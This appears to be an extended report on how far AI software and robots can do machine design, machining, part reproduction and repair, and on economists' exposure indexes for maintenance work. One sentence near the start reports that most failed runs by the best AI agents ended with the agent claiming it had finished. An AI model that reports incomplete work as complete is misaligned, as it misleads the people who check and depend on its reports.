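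On four of those tasks, agents succeeded in 13 of 28 runs when they could choose their own software and order of work, and in none of 28 when the task prescribed both. A small firm might therefore get much better results by letting the agent choose its tools than by giving it a fixed chain of programs. A person would still need to spend time checking the work, because most failures of the two best models ended with the agent reporting that it had finished.

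The hardest question is whether a whole mechanism will move as intended. In *Can It Actually Work?*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked four models to design 46 kinds of mechanism, such as clamps, latches and coin sorters, from requests that said what the device should do but not how. They then tested the designs in a physics simulation. At least one model succeeded on 34 of the 46, but the best, Fable 5.1, solved only five of the 15 most complex. All four were weakest where parts touch, slide or lock, and the infeed depends on that kind of contact.

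Simulation made a large difference. GPT-6 Astra solved one task when it had only the requirements, eight when it could also use a simulator, and 22 when the system tested every required function and reported in detail what had gone wrong. In one case, Fable's gripper passed a short test, but in a longer one the object tipped over after release and the second grasp missed it. Fable widened the pads and the support, and the gripper then worked twice in a row. Debugging an infeed involves many similar problems, where the first carton leaves something slightly out of place for the second.

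Zhang and colleagues also printed and assembled a few of the designs but didn't measure how reliably they worked. Diode Computers built three working electronic devices, including a speakerphone, from Fable 5.2's designs, according to EconoTimes' *Diode Computers Builds Three Devices From Claude Fable 5.2 Designs* (2026). AI designs can therefore work outside a simulation, but a speakerphone has few moving parts and doesn't have to handle 40 cartons a minute for years.

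### Programming the machine tool

A computer-controlled machine tool cuts metal by following a program of movements. Someone must first choose the cutters, their speeds, the order of the cuts and how to clamp the part. LLMs used to be little help with this. *Knowledge Graph Fusion with Large Language Models* (2025) cites a test in which GPT-4 could write programs only for simple operations such as drilling.

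Most of the work of planning how to machine a part can now be done without a programmer, at least in simulation. *MillBill* (2026) describes a system in which an LLM chooses the operations, cutters and speeds. Ordinary geometric software then calculates the movements, simulates the cutting and sends any errors back to the LLM. On 100 parts from a public library, the system brought 97.4% of the surface to within 0.1 millimetres of the design, taking an average of 16 minutes per part. An agent based on GPT-6 Astra that wrote its own geometry code reached 94.3%.

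That comparison favours MillBill, which had up to three tries with feedback, while the GPT-6 agent had no feedback from the simulator. With one try, MillBill reached 95.6%. The LLM also added very little, since the geometric software reached 97.0% with a standard plan and no LLM.

These percentages are shares of the surface, and an error in a small area can make a part scrap. The seat for a 52-millimetre bearing, for example, often has a total tolerance of 0.03 millimetres, far tighter than the 0.1 in the test. The simulation also ignored vibration, wear and the bending of the cutter, and it didn't check threads or whether anyone could clamp the part. Ninety of the 100 parts had to be cut from more than one side, so a machinist would have to turn them over and reclamp them accurately. Gao and colleagues had agents use professional machining software and counted a task only if the result met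 every requirement. No model scored above 12.5 out of 100.

A machinist could probably accept a program like MillBill's for the infeed's brackets and plates after a quick check. The bearing seats would need a trial cut and a measurement.

### Remaking a part that nobody sells

Machine builders and repair shops also make single copies of discontinued parts. Suppose the shaft under the carton machine's gearbox bearing is too worn to reuse, and the maker's drawing is lost. A technician cleans the shaft and scans it with a laser or structured light, which produces a mesh of small triangles. Someone turns the mesh into a CAD model with proper cylinders and edges, corrects it for wear, adds tolerances and chooses a material. A machinist then makes the part, or a 3D printer does if the loads are low.

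AI helps most with turning the mesh into a CAD model. *CADENA* (2026) notes that many scanned parts and old archives exist only as raw geometry, and that many AI systems write a whole CAD program in one pass without checking the shape it produces. An obvious improvement is to compare the result with the scan and correct it. *ICAD* (2026) searches for a matching program without any trained model, but still describes the general problem as open.

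The scan itself can be poor. *GenCAD-3D* (2025) reports scans of 51 printed parts that had noise, blurred edges and gaps where the part rested on the table. *EBuddy* (2026) describes a robot-assisted scan of a damaged impeller, a wheel with thin blades, before a repair that adds new metal. The deep, narrow gaps between the blades were hard to capture with standard scanning movements. A plain shaft is much easier to scan, but a micrometer measures its important diameters better.

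Even a perfect scan records the shaft as it is now. If the shaft measures 24.96 millimetres where a bearing with a 25-millimetre bore sits, an exact copy will be loose from the first day. A common fit for such a shaft calls for a diameter between 25.002 and 25.015 millimetres. An engineer would infer this from the bearing, and an LLM could too. But the original designer may have chosen a looser fit, for example to let the bearing slide as the shaft warms and lengthens.

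The shape doesn't reveal the material either. A handheld X-ray analyser can identify many of the metals in a steel part but can't measure carbon, which largely determines how hard the steel can become. A hardness tester can check the surface, but a laboratory usually has to cut the part up to find out how deep the hard layer goes. That is acceptable for a broken shaft but not for the only working one. If the builder guesses wrong and uses soft steel, the new shaft will fit but wear out early. Copying the old shaft can also repeat a mistake, since it may have failed because it was too weak for the job.

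### Debugging and acceptance

Judging by the steps in *how custom automated machines are designed*, debugging the infeed in the workshop is much like commissioning a retrofit, except that the motors also need tuning. AI can again do much of the work on the control code, but a person has to load the packs, tighten the belt and file the edge that tears the film.

An AI model could help with this work. If a technician filmed the pusher in slow motion, the model might detect that the packs leave the plate when the pusher brakes, calculate the friction from the frames and suggest a gentler motion. A redesigned bracket could be ready for machining within the hour. The builder could then learn more by trial, because each change would take less engineering time.

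The acceptance test has to show that the infeed is reliable, but a short run is weak evidence of that, as it was for the repair of the random stops. If the infeed jams on average once per 1,000 cartons, a run of 1,000 cartons still has a 37% chance of finishing without a jam. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below one jam per 1,000 takes about 3,000 cartons without a jam, or 75 minutes at full speed.

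Even then, the calculation holds only if the test cartons resemble those the plant will use. If all 3,000 come from one dry pallet, the test won't show how the machine handles damp cardboard or overfilled packs. The customer's operators often know which batches cause trouble, so a good test includes some of the worst packs and cartons they can find.

### How much of the job is desk work

The case for rapid automation is that engineers design at a computer and produce files that software can check. Stevenson thinks they are heading towards mainly automated design of mechanical parts, and the 2026 scores support him. Judging by these scores, an engineer with good AI tools could also soon compare ten concepts for the infeed in the time that one concept takes now.

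The case against is that the benchmarks supply the requirements, whereas on the infeed somebody has to discover that the film will change, that operators clear jams by reaching in from the left and that the floor slopes. These details differ between plants, and DMC's *custom machine building mechanical assembly* notes that space limits and the machines that the new one must connect to also vary from project to project. After the design phase, Matrix gives a firm price for buying, making and programming the machine, but only a budget estimate for installing and starting it at the customer's site. One likely reason is that the site is the hardest part to predict.

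Builders rarely publish how the hours divide among these steps. Automation Primer's *The True Cost of Custom Machinery* (2015) describes a quotation template with example rates of half an hour of electrical design per sensor, half an hour of programming per input and a quarter of an hour per machining operation. At those rates, an infeed with 12 sensors, 12 inputs and 120 machining operations would take 12 hours of electrical design and programming and 30 hours of machining. The rates are not measurements, and the total leaves out mechanical design and debugging, which could easily take longer than all the work it includes.

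Engineering still costs enough to matter to builders. Pienta writes in *Design Cost Savings Into Machines* that his firm, which builds roll-handling and packaging systems, concentrates on cutting engineering time when it designs a custom machine. AI design tools could therefore lower the price noticeably.

They would shorten the schedule less. *Custom Machine Building*, a supplier's guide, allows four to eight weeks for making and buying the parts and another four to eight for assembly and debugging. If AI designed the infeed in a day and nothing else changed, the plant would still wait two to four months for it. Bought parts typically take longest to arrive, so an AI model might save time soonest by picking a motor the supplier has in stock.

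## How economists score exposure to AI software

Economists compare hundreds of occupations by giving each one an exposure score, which measures how far a technology's abilities overlap with the occupation's tasks. This method is coarser than judging whether AI could trace a fault or design an infeed, which requires a close look at one machine. Most recent scores cover only software, and economists score exposure to robots separately.

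### Calculating a score

Economists usually start from O\*NET, which lists 16 tasks for industrial machinery mechanics. Raters, who may be people or an LLM, give each task a score *s* for how much AI could help with it. The economists then multiply each score by a weight *w* and add up the results:

*E* = *w*₁*s*₁ + *w*₂*s*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*s*ₙ

The weights add up to 1. They can all be equal, or they can reflect how important workers consider each task or how much time it takes.

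The most widely used scale comes from *GPTs are GPTs* (2023) by Eloundou, Manning, Mishkin and Rock. A task scores 1 if an LLM alone could at least halve the time it takes without lowering quality. It scores 0.5 if the LLM would need extra software built around it to do this, and 0 if even the extra software wouldn't be enough.

The table applies this scale to five of the mechanic's tasks. The importance ratings, on O\*NET's scale from 1 to 5, come from *Repair or maintain the operating condition of industrial production or processing machinery* (2026), a page on Singulariki, a website that compiles occupational data. The time shares are invented and the scores are illustrative, but according to Singulariki, Eloundou's dataset gives the mechanic's main repair task a 0.

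| Task | Importance | Share of time | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Take machinery apart to remove parts and make repairs | 4.1 | 40% | 0 |
| Clean, lubricate or adjust machinery | 4.2 | 30% | 0 |
| Diagnose problems from test results, error messages and operators' reports | 3.8 | 20% | 0.5 |
| Record repairs and maintenance | 4.0 | 5% | 1 |
| Study blueprints or manuals | 3.8 | 5% | 0.5 |

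The five tasks score 0.40 on average with equal weights. Weighting by importance barely changes the average, to 0.39, because workers rate all five about equally important. Weighting by time lowers it to 0.18 because the mechanic spends 70% of the time on tasks that score 0.

Giving half credit to tasks that need extra software is also a choice. Economists could give these tasks no credit, since the software may not exist yet, or full credit, since someone may soon write it.

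| Weights | No credit for extra software | Half credit | Full credit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Equal | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Importance | 0.20 | 0.39 | 0.58 |
| Time | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.30 |

The same five tasks can therefore score anywhere from 0.05 to 0.60, even if everyone agrees on what AI can do. Even the time-weighted score can overstate the labour AI would save, because a task gets full credit if AI halves its time. A score of 0.30 could mean a saving of only 15%.

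### From routine tasks to LLM ratings

Economists began to analyse automation by task after Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003) divided work into routine tasks, which follow rules that a programmer can write down, and non-routine tasks, which don't. They found that computers replaced workers in routine tasks and complemented workers in non-routine tasks that involved thinking or dealing with others.

Their distinction became standard in economics, but repair work mixes routine tasks, such as greasing a chain every Monday, with non-routine ones, such as finding out why a machine stops at random. Acemoglu and Autor (2011) sorted broad groups of occupations and classed production, craft and repair work together as routine, which puts a mechanic in the same group as an assembly-line worker. Machine learning has also weakened the distinction, because an LLM can learn from examples without anyone writing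 down the rules.

Frey and Osborne (2013) estimated the probability that computers, including computer-controlled robots, could take over each of 702 occupations. They and a group of machine-learning researchers first labelled 70 occupations by hand as automatable or not. A statistical model then predicted the label for the rest from nine O\*NET measures of job requirements that were hard to automate, such as finger dexterity, originality and persuasion. About 47% of US workers were in occupations with a probability above 70%.

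Industrial machinery mechanics fell just below that line at 67%, according to the website AI Job Watch. The figure is the model's estimate of how likely the occupation is to belong with those the experts had labelled automatable, not the share of a mechanic's tasks that machines could do.

The 47% figure became famous, but critics objected that the method assumes everyone in an occupation does the same work. Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn (2016) used data on what individual workers do and put the US figure at 9%.

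Felten, Raj and Seamans (2021) asked people in an online survey how closely ten AI applications, such as image recognition, relate to the abilities that O\*NET lists. An occupation scores high if it depends heavily on abilities that AI relates to. According to Singulariki, only 13% of occupations score lower than mechanics. The abilities mechanics need most include manual dexterity, finger dexterity and precise control. Government statisticians in the US and Canada have since used this index. The scores aren't probabilities, and they don't show whether AI would replace workers or help them.

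Eloundou and colleagues went back to scoring tasks instead of abilities, using ratings from both experts on LLMs and GPT-4. On their scale, mechanics score about 0.2 with no credit for extra software, 0.3 with half credit and 0.4 with full credit. The full-credit score puts them at the 35th percentile.

In *Who Counts as Exposed?*, Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026) call this the dominant benchmark, but they object that its GPT-4 ratings come from a single model and are unexplained. Economists still use those 2023 ratings, partly because the procedure wasn't designed to be repeated.

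*What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink, 2026) instead estimates what AI could learn in future. An LLM rated how feasible it would be to train AI on each task by reinforcement learning, in which a model practises and is graded on each attempt. Installation and maintenance occupations average 11.3 out of 100, compared with 49.2 for office work. However, the index covers only training in software, so any task that requires a body automatically scores 0. This rule largely explains the low score for maintenance, and progress in robotics wouldn't change it.

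Frey and Osborne's estimate puts mechanics at the 56th percentile, well above where the two later indexes put them. One likely reason is that Frey and Osborne included robots.

### Low AI exposure and high automation risk in Canada

The same contrast appears within a single study, Statistics Canada's *Potential occupational exposure to artificial intelligence and automation among certified journeypersons* (2026). It covers 19 trades that offer certification in every province and territory, including machinists, heavy-duty equipment mechanics, plumbers and cooks. All 19 fall in the less exposed half of occupations on an AI index derived from one by Felten and colleagues. Yet 20.3% of their workers have a high risk of automation (a probability of at least 70%), compared with 12.8% of workers in other occupations.

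These results are compatible because they concern different technologies. Statistics Canada uses "AI" for technology that does complex, non-routine mental work and "automation" for machines that do simple, routine work. A machinist who makes the same part all day could have low exposure to AI and a high risk from automation.

The AI index gives everyone in an occupation the same score, while the automation estimate, like the work of Arntz and colleagues, uses data on individuals, such as how often they negotiate, give advice or do physical work. The automation estimate could therefore show a lower risk for a machinist who makes one-off parts and advises customers than for one who runs a single machine.

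The 20.3% estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 14.1% to 26.5%, and the data on workers' skills date from 2016. The estimate is also an average across very different trades, so it doesn't show the risk for industrial mechanics.

Neither measure covers robots that run on foundation models, the kind it would take to replace the carton machine's gearbox bearing. The AI index excludes them because they do physical work, and the automation estimate does so because they aren't limited to simple, routine tasks.

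### Scores based on what people do with AI

In March 2026, Anthropic published a measure called observed exposure, which combines Eloundou's ratings with data on how people use its Claude models. A task counts only if it is rated feasible and appears often enough in Claude's work-related traffic. Tasks that people hand over entirely count in full, and tasks where Claude assists a person count half. Anthropic then averages the tasks, weighting each by the time it takes.

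Computer programmers have the highest score, at 75%. About 30% of US workers score zero, including motorcycle mechanics, cooks and bartenders. Anthropic's report doesn't give a figure for industrial machinery mechanics.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics projects slightly slower job growth from 2024 to 2034 for occupations with higher observed exposure. Projected growth is 0.6 percentage points lower for every 10 percentage points of additional exposure. Eloundou's ratings alone do not correlate with the projections.

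For mechanics, though, the measure has a serious flaw. Mouchel and colleagues point out that it can't count a task that Eloundou's ratings put at 0, however often people use Claude for it. The mechanic's main repair task is rated 0, so its observed exposure would stay at zero even if thousands of mechanics asked Claude every day how to free a seized bearing and Anthropic matched those conversations to that task. *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?* (2026) concludes that a score built this way can't serve as independent evidence of how many people have adopted AI.

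Anthropic's usage data also miss workers who don't type on the job, such as a mechanic in greasy gloves who phones a colleague instead of opening a chat window. Workers who use AI through their plant's maintenance software are missing too if that software runs on another company's model.

The data can also overstate use by mechanics. Anthropic matches conversations to tasks without knowing who the user is, so an engineer or a student who asks for machine-tool code can raise the mechanics' score. According to Singulariki, programming computer-controlled machinery appears in conversations with Claude more often than any other mechanics' task.

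Surveys avoid this problem by asking workers directly about their AI use. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) surveyed a nationally representative sample of US workers. Exposure scores explained some of the differences in AI use between occupations and tasks, but far from all.

### The government's four categories

Measures of AI exposure don't entirely agree, according to Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market*. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories* (2026) combines five sources to sort 831 occupations into four groups: low, moderate, high and very high exposure. Three of the sources are theoretical: the index by Felten and colleagues, Eloundou's ratings, and a similar set of ratings by GPT-3.5. The other two use data from Anthropic's Claude and Microsoft's Copilot.

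The Bureau ranks all occupations within each source, then takes each occupation's median rank in the theoretical sources and its median rank in the usage sources. An algorithm groups occupations with similar pairs of medians. TechInformed reports that the very high group contains 206 occupations. Singulariki gives mechanics' ranks on measures from three of the five sources: the 13th percentile for Felten's index, the 31st for Copilot use and the 35th for Eloundou's ratings with full credit.

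The five sources agree partly because they overlap. The GPT-3.5 ratings use Eloundou's method, and Anthropic's measure uses Eloundou's ratings, so three of the five would share any flaw in that method.

Ranks also don't show changes that affect every occupation equally, so they would stay the same if AI became twice as useful in all of them. The Bureau warns that its categories are relative and don't predict employment, wages or the replacement of workers. It also notes that the theoretical sources assume AI no more advanced than that of mid-2023, which is far behind the models of late 2026.

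### What experienced workers think of AI's answers

Researchers can give AI tasks and ask experienced workers to judge the results, instead of predicting what it could do. For *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) first had GPT-4 pick out the O\*NET tasks in which an LLM could save at least 10% of the time. They turned these into written assignments, which 41 LLMs completed. People with experience in each occupation then rated the answers from 1 to 9, where 7 or more means a manager could use the answer without edits.

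In installation, maintenance and repair, 69.0% of answers reached that level, the highest share of the 22 job families. The average was 60%, and the lowest was 49.8%, in legal work.

The study excludes purely physical work, so its result doesn't contradict the low exposure scores. It shows that LLMs are good at the written part of maintenance, but it doesn't show that this part is large. In the five-task example, recording repairs and studying manuals take 10% of the mechanic's time. If AI could do 69% of that without edits, it would cover about 7% of the mechanic's work.

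Maintenance is also barely ahead of other manual work, such as construction, which scored 68.4%. Maintenance had only 920 ratings, so its margin of error is at least three percentage points.

The test was easier than a real diagnosis in two ways. Like the diagnostic quizzes, the assignments supplied all the information the LLM needed. The raters also judged only the written answer, not a repaired machine, so an answer that confidently blamed the wrong part could have passed.

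But the LLMs tested are now old. The best models' success rate on tasks that take a person an hour and a half rose from about 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to over 70% in the third quarter of 2025. If that pace continues, Mertens and colleagues expect LLMs to succeed 88–97% of the time on most such text-based tasks by 2030.

### Diagnosis in one line

Many weaknesses in exposure scores come from the task descriptions. O\*NET describes diagnosis in two lines, which VaView reproduces. One covers observing and testing machinery with voltmeters and other devices, and the other covers analysing test results, error messages and what operators say. A rater who sees only the second line might reasonably give it a 1, since LLMs are good at analysing information.

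But on the carton machine, the mechanic also had to choose what to measure, film the lamps until the machine stopped again, and bend the cable by hand. The rating depends on how much of this work the rater imagines. In the five-task example, changing the score for diagnosis from 0 to 1 raises the time-weighted total from 0.08 to 0.28.

Mouchel and colleagues tried to solve this problem by having LLMs split each task into two to five parts and rate the task by the part that takes most of the time. They also gave the LLMs information about working conditions and recent uses of AI. General paediatricians scored 0.48 on Eloundou's scale but 0.05 in one version of the new index, though that version also used different LLMs and adjusted the scores to match Claude usage.

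The new rule can instead understate exposure. If waiting for the next stop takes up most of a diagnosis, the whole task could get a 0, even if AI does all the reasoning. Mouchel and colleagues found that people use Claude for some tasks their index scores at 0, mostly because those tasks include some writing.

Economists also score tasks as though they were separate, which the Bureau of Labor Statistics acknowledges. A mechanic who opens a gearbox to replace a bearing may notice a damaged gear, which changes the diagnosis, the parts order and the written record. Anthropic cites a theory by Gans and Goldfarb in which AI may affect employment only once it has reached every task in a job. If that theory fits maintenance well, a 0 for taking machinery apart matters more than the average score.

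### Right order, wrong level

Even with better task descriptions, a score depends heavily on the rules and the rater. Mouchel and colleagues calculated how many US workers are in occupations that score above 0.5 on Eloundou's scale. The total is 5.5 million with no credit for extra software, 36.2 million with half credit, and 74.1 million with full credit. They argue that no data can settle which amount of credit is right, because the choice is about how much unrealised potential to count.

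LLM raters can also misjudge how many answers are acceptable. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (Lyu and Thompson, 2026) used data from the survey by Mertens and colleagues to compare 33 setups of LLM raters with the experienced workers. Every setup ranked the answers better than chance, but the share of answers rated acceptable ranged from 3.0% to 97.9% across setups, compared with 61.1% for the workers.

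For example, if a worker rates five answers 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9, and an LLM rates them 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, both put the answers in the same order. But the worker accepts three of the answers and the LLM accepts none.

Lyu and Thompson used LLMs to judge AI's answers rather than the exposure of tasks, but exposure ratings have a similar problem. When Mouchel and colleagues had seven LLMs rate the same tasks by the same rules, the average score ranged from 0.21 to 0.37, depending on the LLM. *How exposed is work to robotics?* (2026) had seven people and an LLM rate how AI and robot capabilities relate to human abilities, and also found that some raters gave higher scores on average than others.

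The order isn't fully reliable either. The best judge in Lyu and Thompson's comparison agreed with workers on about 66% of pairs of answers, and a simple program based only on which words an answer contained agreed on 64%.

Raters do better at separating physical tasks from other tasks, which is the distinction that matters most for mechanics. If one physical and one non-physical task are picked at random, the non-physical one is rated as more exposed about 82% of the time in Eloundou's ratings (counting ties as half) and 87–92% of the time in the newer ratings by Mouchel and colleagues. Mechanics' low rank for exposure to software is therefore probably right, but a specific score such as 0.3 is much less informative about their work.

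## How economists score exposure to robots

Economists score exposure to robots separately from exposure to software, because software scores give little or no credit for physical tasks. A mechanic's low software score therefore doesn't measure the mechanic's exposure to robots. *How exposed is work to robotics?*, an October 2026 paper by Sebastian Sartor, Robert Seamans and Neil Thompson, ranks the 22 US job families by exposure to software and by exposure to robots. The two rankings are almost the reverse of each other, with a correlation of −0.93.

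In that paper, installation and repair is one of the job families most exposed to robots. But Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026), published a few days earlier, lists general repair among the jobs robots can do least of. Both results can be right because the studies measure different things.

### Scores based on patents and on repetition

The economist Michael Webb created an early score for exposure to robots in 2019 by comparing the text of robot patents with O\*NET's task descriptions. The more a task's wording overlaps with the patents, the higher it scores. Sartor and colleagues object that the score reflects the robots of past decades, which were mostly programmed machines doing structured, repetitive factory tasks. Matching words also leaves out working conditions. A mechanic who welds a cracked frame behind a conveyor could get a higher score because of patents on robots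 that weld identical car bodies.

Lin, Jacobs and Duncombe (2024), in *Collaborative Robots in the Workplace*, scored occupations for "cobots", robots designed to work directly with people. They tried several formulas and compared the results with occupations that earlier researchers had already sorted by hand. One formula adds three measures of physical work (time spent crouching, bending and using the hands) to a measure of repetition, then subtracts four measures of decision-making, including how serious a mistake would be. Each is measured in standard deviations from the average occupation. With invented numbers, a mechanic and a hand packer might compare like this:

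| Part of the score | Mechanic | Hand packer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Physical work (three measures added up) | +3.0 | +2.0 |
| Repetition | −0.5 | +1.5 |
| Decision-making (four measures, subtracted) | +2.0 | −2.0 |
| Total | 0.5 | 5.5 |

The mechanic's job is more physical, but the packer's job gets a far higher exposure score because it is repetitive and involves few decisions. That seems right for the robots of 2024, which people had to set up for each task.

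The physical part of the formula is harder to defend for repair work. It gives mechanics a higher score for crouching and twisting. Those postures injure people, which is a good reason to want a robot, but they are also signs of a cramped workplace, where robots do badly.

### Sixteen robot capabilities and fifty-two human abilities

Sartor and colleagues wanted a measure that wasn't tied to existing robots. They had an LLM extract the capabilities named in 78 documents on robotics and condense them into 16, such as grasping, tool use, moving over ground, sensing touch and force, and reasoning about tasks. They compared the 16 capabilities with the 52 abilities that O\*NET uses to describe occupations, which range from manual dexterity to written comprehension.

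That makes 832 pairs of a capability and an ability. A second LLM rated how closely each pair is related, from 0 (unrelated) to 4 (strongly related). It rated every pair 20 times, taking the viewpoint of a robotics engineer, an occupational therapist, an industrial engineer and a safety inspector in turn. The average rating divided by 4 is the pair's relatedness, *X*, which lies between 0 and 1. Adding up the 16 values for one ability gives that ability's total relatedness to robotics:

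*R* = *X*₁ + *X*₂ + … + *X*₁₆

For manual dexterity, the four capabilities that involve handling objects each score 1. Physical collaboration with people scores 0.97, and the other eleven together add about 2, so *R* is 7.00 out of a possible 16. For written comprehension, *R* is only 1.06.

An occupation's raw score is a weighted average of *R* over the 52 abilities:

*E* = (*w*₁*R*₁ + *w*₂*R*₂ + … + *w*₅₂*R*₅₂) / (*w*₁ + *w*₂ + … + *w*₅₂)

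The weight *w* of an ability is (*I*/5) × (*L*/7), where *I* is the ability's importance in the occupation, which O\*NET rates from 1 to 5, and *L* is the level of the ability the occupation requires, rated from 0 to 7. The following example uses only two abilities, with real values of *R* but invented importance and level ratings.

| | Manual dexterity | Written comprehension |
| --- | --- | --- |
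| Relatedness to robotics, *R* | 7.00 | 1.06 |
| Mechanic: importance and level | 4 and 4.2 | 3 and 3.5 |
| Mechanic: weight | 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 | 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 |
| Lawyer: importance and level | 1 and 0.7 | 5 and 5.6 |
| Lawyer: weight | 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02 | 1.0 × 0.8 = 0.80 |

The mechanic's score is (0.48 × 7.00 + 0.30 × 1.06) / 0.78, or 4.7. The lawyer's is (0.02 × 7.00 + 0.80 × 1.06) / 0.82, or 1.2.

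The last step puts all 774 occupations on a common scale. It subtracts the average raw score, *μ*, and divides by the standard deviation, *σ*:

*Z* = (*E* − *μ*) / *σ*

An occupation with a *Z* of 1 is one standard deviation more exposed than the average occupation. Scores run from −2.38 for university foreign-language teachers to 2.11 for pile-driver operators.

Installation and repair jobs average 0.92 for exposure to robots, the fifth-highest of the 22 job families. On an index of exposure to language models, the same family averages −0.84, the fourth-lowest. If scores follow a bell curve, those averages are at roughly the 82nd percentile for robots and the 20th for language models. The family includes industrial machinery mechanics and millwrights, but also car mechanics and people who install telephone lines. Either of the first two trades could therefore score above or below the family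 average.

### Why the index is an upper bound

The LLM was instructed to assume that the robot has the capability in question and to ignore cost, reliability and regulation, so the index doesn't measure how well robots can do the work. Tool use therefore counts in full, even though no published test has shown a robot freeing a seized bearing from a worn shaft. Sartor and colleagues call the result an upper bound on where physical automation could affect work, and they expect robots to take on only part of the work that the index flags.

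"Upper bound" is a loose description, though, because the score has no unit. A score of 0.92 gives only the family's position relative to other families. It doesn't mean that robots could do at most 92% of repair work, or any other share of it. The authors advise treating the index as a ranking, because their seven human raters put 50 of the pairs in much the same order as the LLM but rated 82% of them higher than it did.

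Even the ranking contains less information about robots than the long calculation suggests. As a check, Sartor and colleagues built a crude version that ignored the 16 capabilities and gave 1 to each of the 19 abilities that O\*NET classes as physical or psychomotor (concerned with controlled movement) and 0 to all the others. Its ranking had a correlation of 0.93 with the full one, so a high score for maintenance mostly reflects the fact that maintenance is physical. O\*NET's descriptions of the occupations would also keep the rankings similar even if two LLMs disagreed a lot, which makes it less reassuring that a different LLM produced nearly the same ranking (a correlation of 0.98).

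Touch is nearly missing from the index, which matters more for mechanics than for most workers. Removing touch and force sensing from the 16 capabilities moves the average occupation by only 0.4 percentile points, less than removing any other capability. One likely reason is that O\*NET's list of abilities includes several kinds of vision and hearing but not touch. The LLM also rated touch and force sensing as only weakly related to manual dexterity, at 0.17, compared with 0.38 for vision. That rating is probably too low for mechanics, who can feel when a thread is about to strip.

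The index also adds capabilities together, whereas a repair usually requires several at once. Suppose that pulling the carton machine's bearing takes a firm grip, a tool, a sense of force and a plan, and that a robot has all of these except the sense of force. The index would give the robot three-quarters of the credit, but without a sense of force it would scratch the shaft or break the puller. The paper acknowledges this limitation.

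Schaal took nearly the opposite approach in his index of exposure to AI and included obstacles such as tacit knowledge and scarce training data in the score. Maintenance, agriculture and construction came out least exposed, whereas all three are among the five most exposed job families in the robot index. Features of this work, such as handling varied objects in awkward places, make it both relevant to robotics and hard for today's machines.

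### What robots have been shown to do

Russell Legate-Yang and Maxim Massenkoff, who did the Anthropic study, started from robots that already exist. They asked whether a robot demonstrated today can do each physical task on O\*NET's list, and if so, in what surroundings. The answers fall into four levels, which can be numbered from 0 to 3:

| Level | Where robots can do the task | Example of such a place |
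| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | Nowhere | – |
| 1 | Only in places designed for robots | A factory assembly line |
| 2 | In orderly places where people also work | A warehouse |
| 3 | In places where conditions keep changing | A street |

An occupation's score is the average level of its tasks, weighted by the time workers spend on each. The study covers about 900 occupations.

Physical tasks take up 46% of US working time, according to 최 (2026), *로봇, 육체 업무 74% 수행 가능⋯사람보다 싼 일은 0.3%에 그쳐*, a Korean news report on Anthropic's study. Robots can do 74% of that physical work at some level, or 34% of all working time. The remaining physical work, 12% of working time, is rated level 0, meaning robots can't do it. The 34% seems very high for late 2026, but Anthropic says robots can do most of these tasks only in limited settings, and it counts self-driving vehicles as robots. Driving and warehouse work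 are among the most exposed jobs, and robots can do 97% of the work in packing jobs.

General repair is at the other end. Anthropic found that present-day robots can do little of it even in highly controlled environments, so many of its tasks must be at level 0. General repair also includes mending doors and drains, so the finding may not apply exactly to industrial mechanics. However, laboratory results give no reason to expect that robots could repair a gearbox much more easily than a drain.

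LLMs don't fill this gap. Anthropic estimates that robots or LLMs could affect about 80% of working time, and describes the rest as highly interpersonal or dependent on physical skills that robots lack. Physical work at level 0 makes up 12 of the remaining 20 percentage points if LLMs can't help with any of it.

These figures are estimates from documents, not measurements in workplaces. 中村 (2026) points out in *ロボットは、人より安く働けるか* that Anthropic's own model, Claude, assessed the tasks and the robots' abilities, and in some cases inferred what a robot can do from examples of similar work. Such inferences could easily overstate what robots can do in repair. For example, robots have taken screws out of hard drives, and a rater might count that as evidence that they can take machinery apart.

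A demonstration is also a lower standard than regular use. In its February review, Epoch AI judged that robots could not yet do the harder tasks reliably enough for wide commercial use.

The study may understate what robots do in maintenance because it defines robots as autonomous machines. That definition seems to exclude robots steered by a person, such as those that coat turbine blades and seal gas mains. Leaving them out makes sense if the question is which work robots can take over.

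### How the same mechanic can score high and low

Sartor and colleagues consider whether robotics relates to a mechanic's abilities, which it plainly does because the job depends on hands, arms and a sense of where things are. Legate-Yang and Massenkoff look at whether any robot has done the mechanic's tasks. Most of those tasks have not been done by any robot.

Dentists show the same split more clearly. They score high on the first index because their work requires very precise hands, and close to zero on the second because robots haven't been shown to do that work. Bank tellers have the reverse scores because the abilities their job requires have little to do with robotics, but machines already handle cash.

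Such cases are exceptions, since the two indexes usually agree. Sartor and colleagues compared them and found a rank correlation of 0.87 across the 22 job families and 0.78 across 774 occupations. But correlations of that size leave a lot of room for individual cases. Ignoring ties, a rank correlation between two lists of *n* items is

*ρ* = 1 − 6*S* / (*n*(*n*² − 1))

where *S* is the sum of the squared differences in rank. With 774 occupations and a *ρ* of 0.78, the typical difference is about 150 places, or 19 percentile points. Across the 22 families, a *ρ* of 0.87 would still allow a single family to be up to 14 places apart on the two lists, provided that the other 21 were in the same order.

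The low score for repair means that robots can do little of the job, but repair can still rank above office work. An accountant scores close to zero because the job has hardly any physical tasks, so a mechanic with a few tasks at level 1 would rank higher while still being in little danger from robots. This is probably part of the reason the two indexes agree as well as they do.

The five mechanic's tasks used earlier to calculate software exposure can also illustrate the second index. The time shares are the same invented ones, and the levels in this table are guesses. Diagnosis, record-keeping and reading manuals count as 0 here, although diagnosis is partly physical.

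| Task | Share of time | Today | Robots overhaul gearboxes in a workshop | Robots repair old machines where they stand |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Take machinery apart and repair it | 40% | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Clean, lubricate or adjust machinery | 30% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Diagnosis, records and manuals | 30% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Score out of 3 | | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1.5 |

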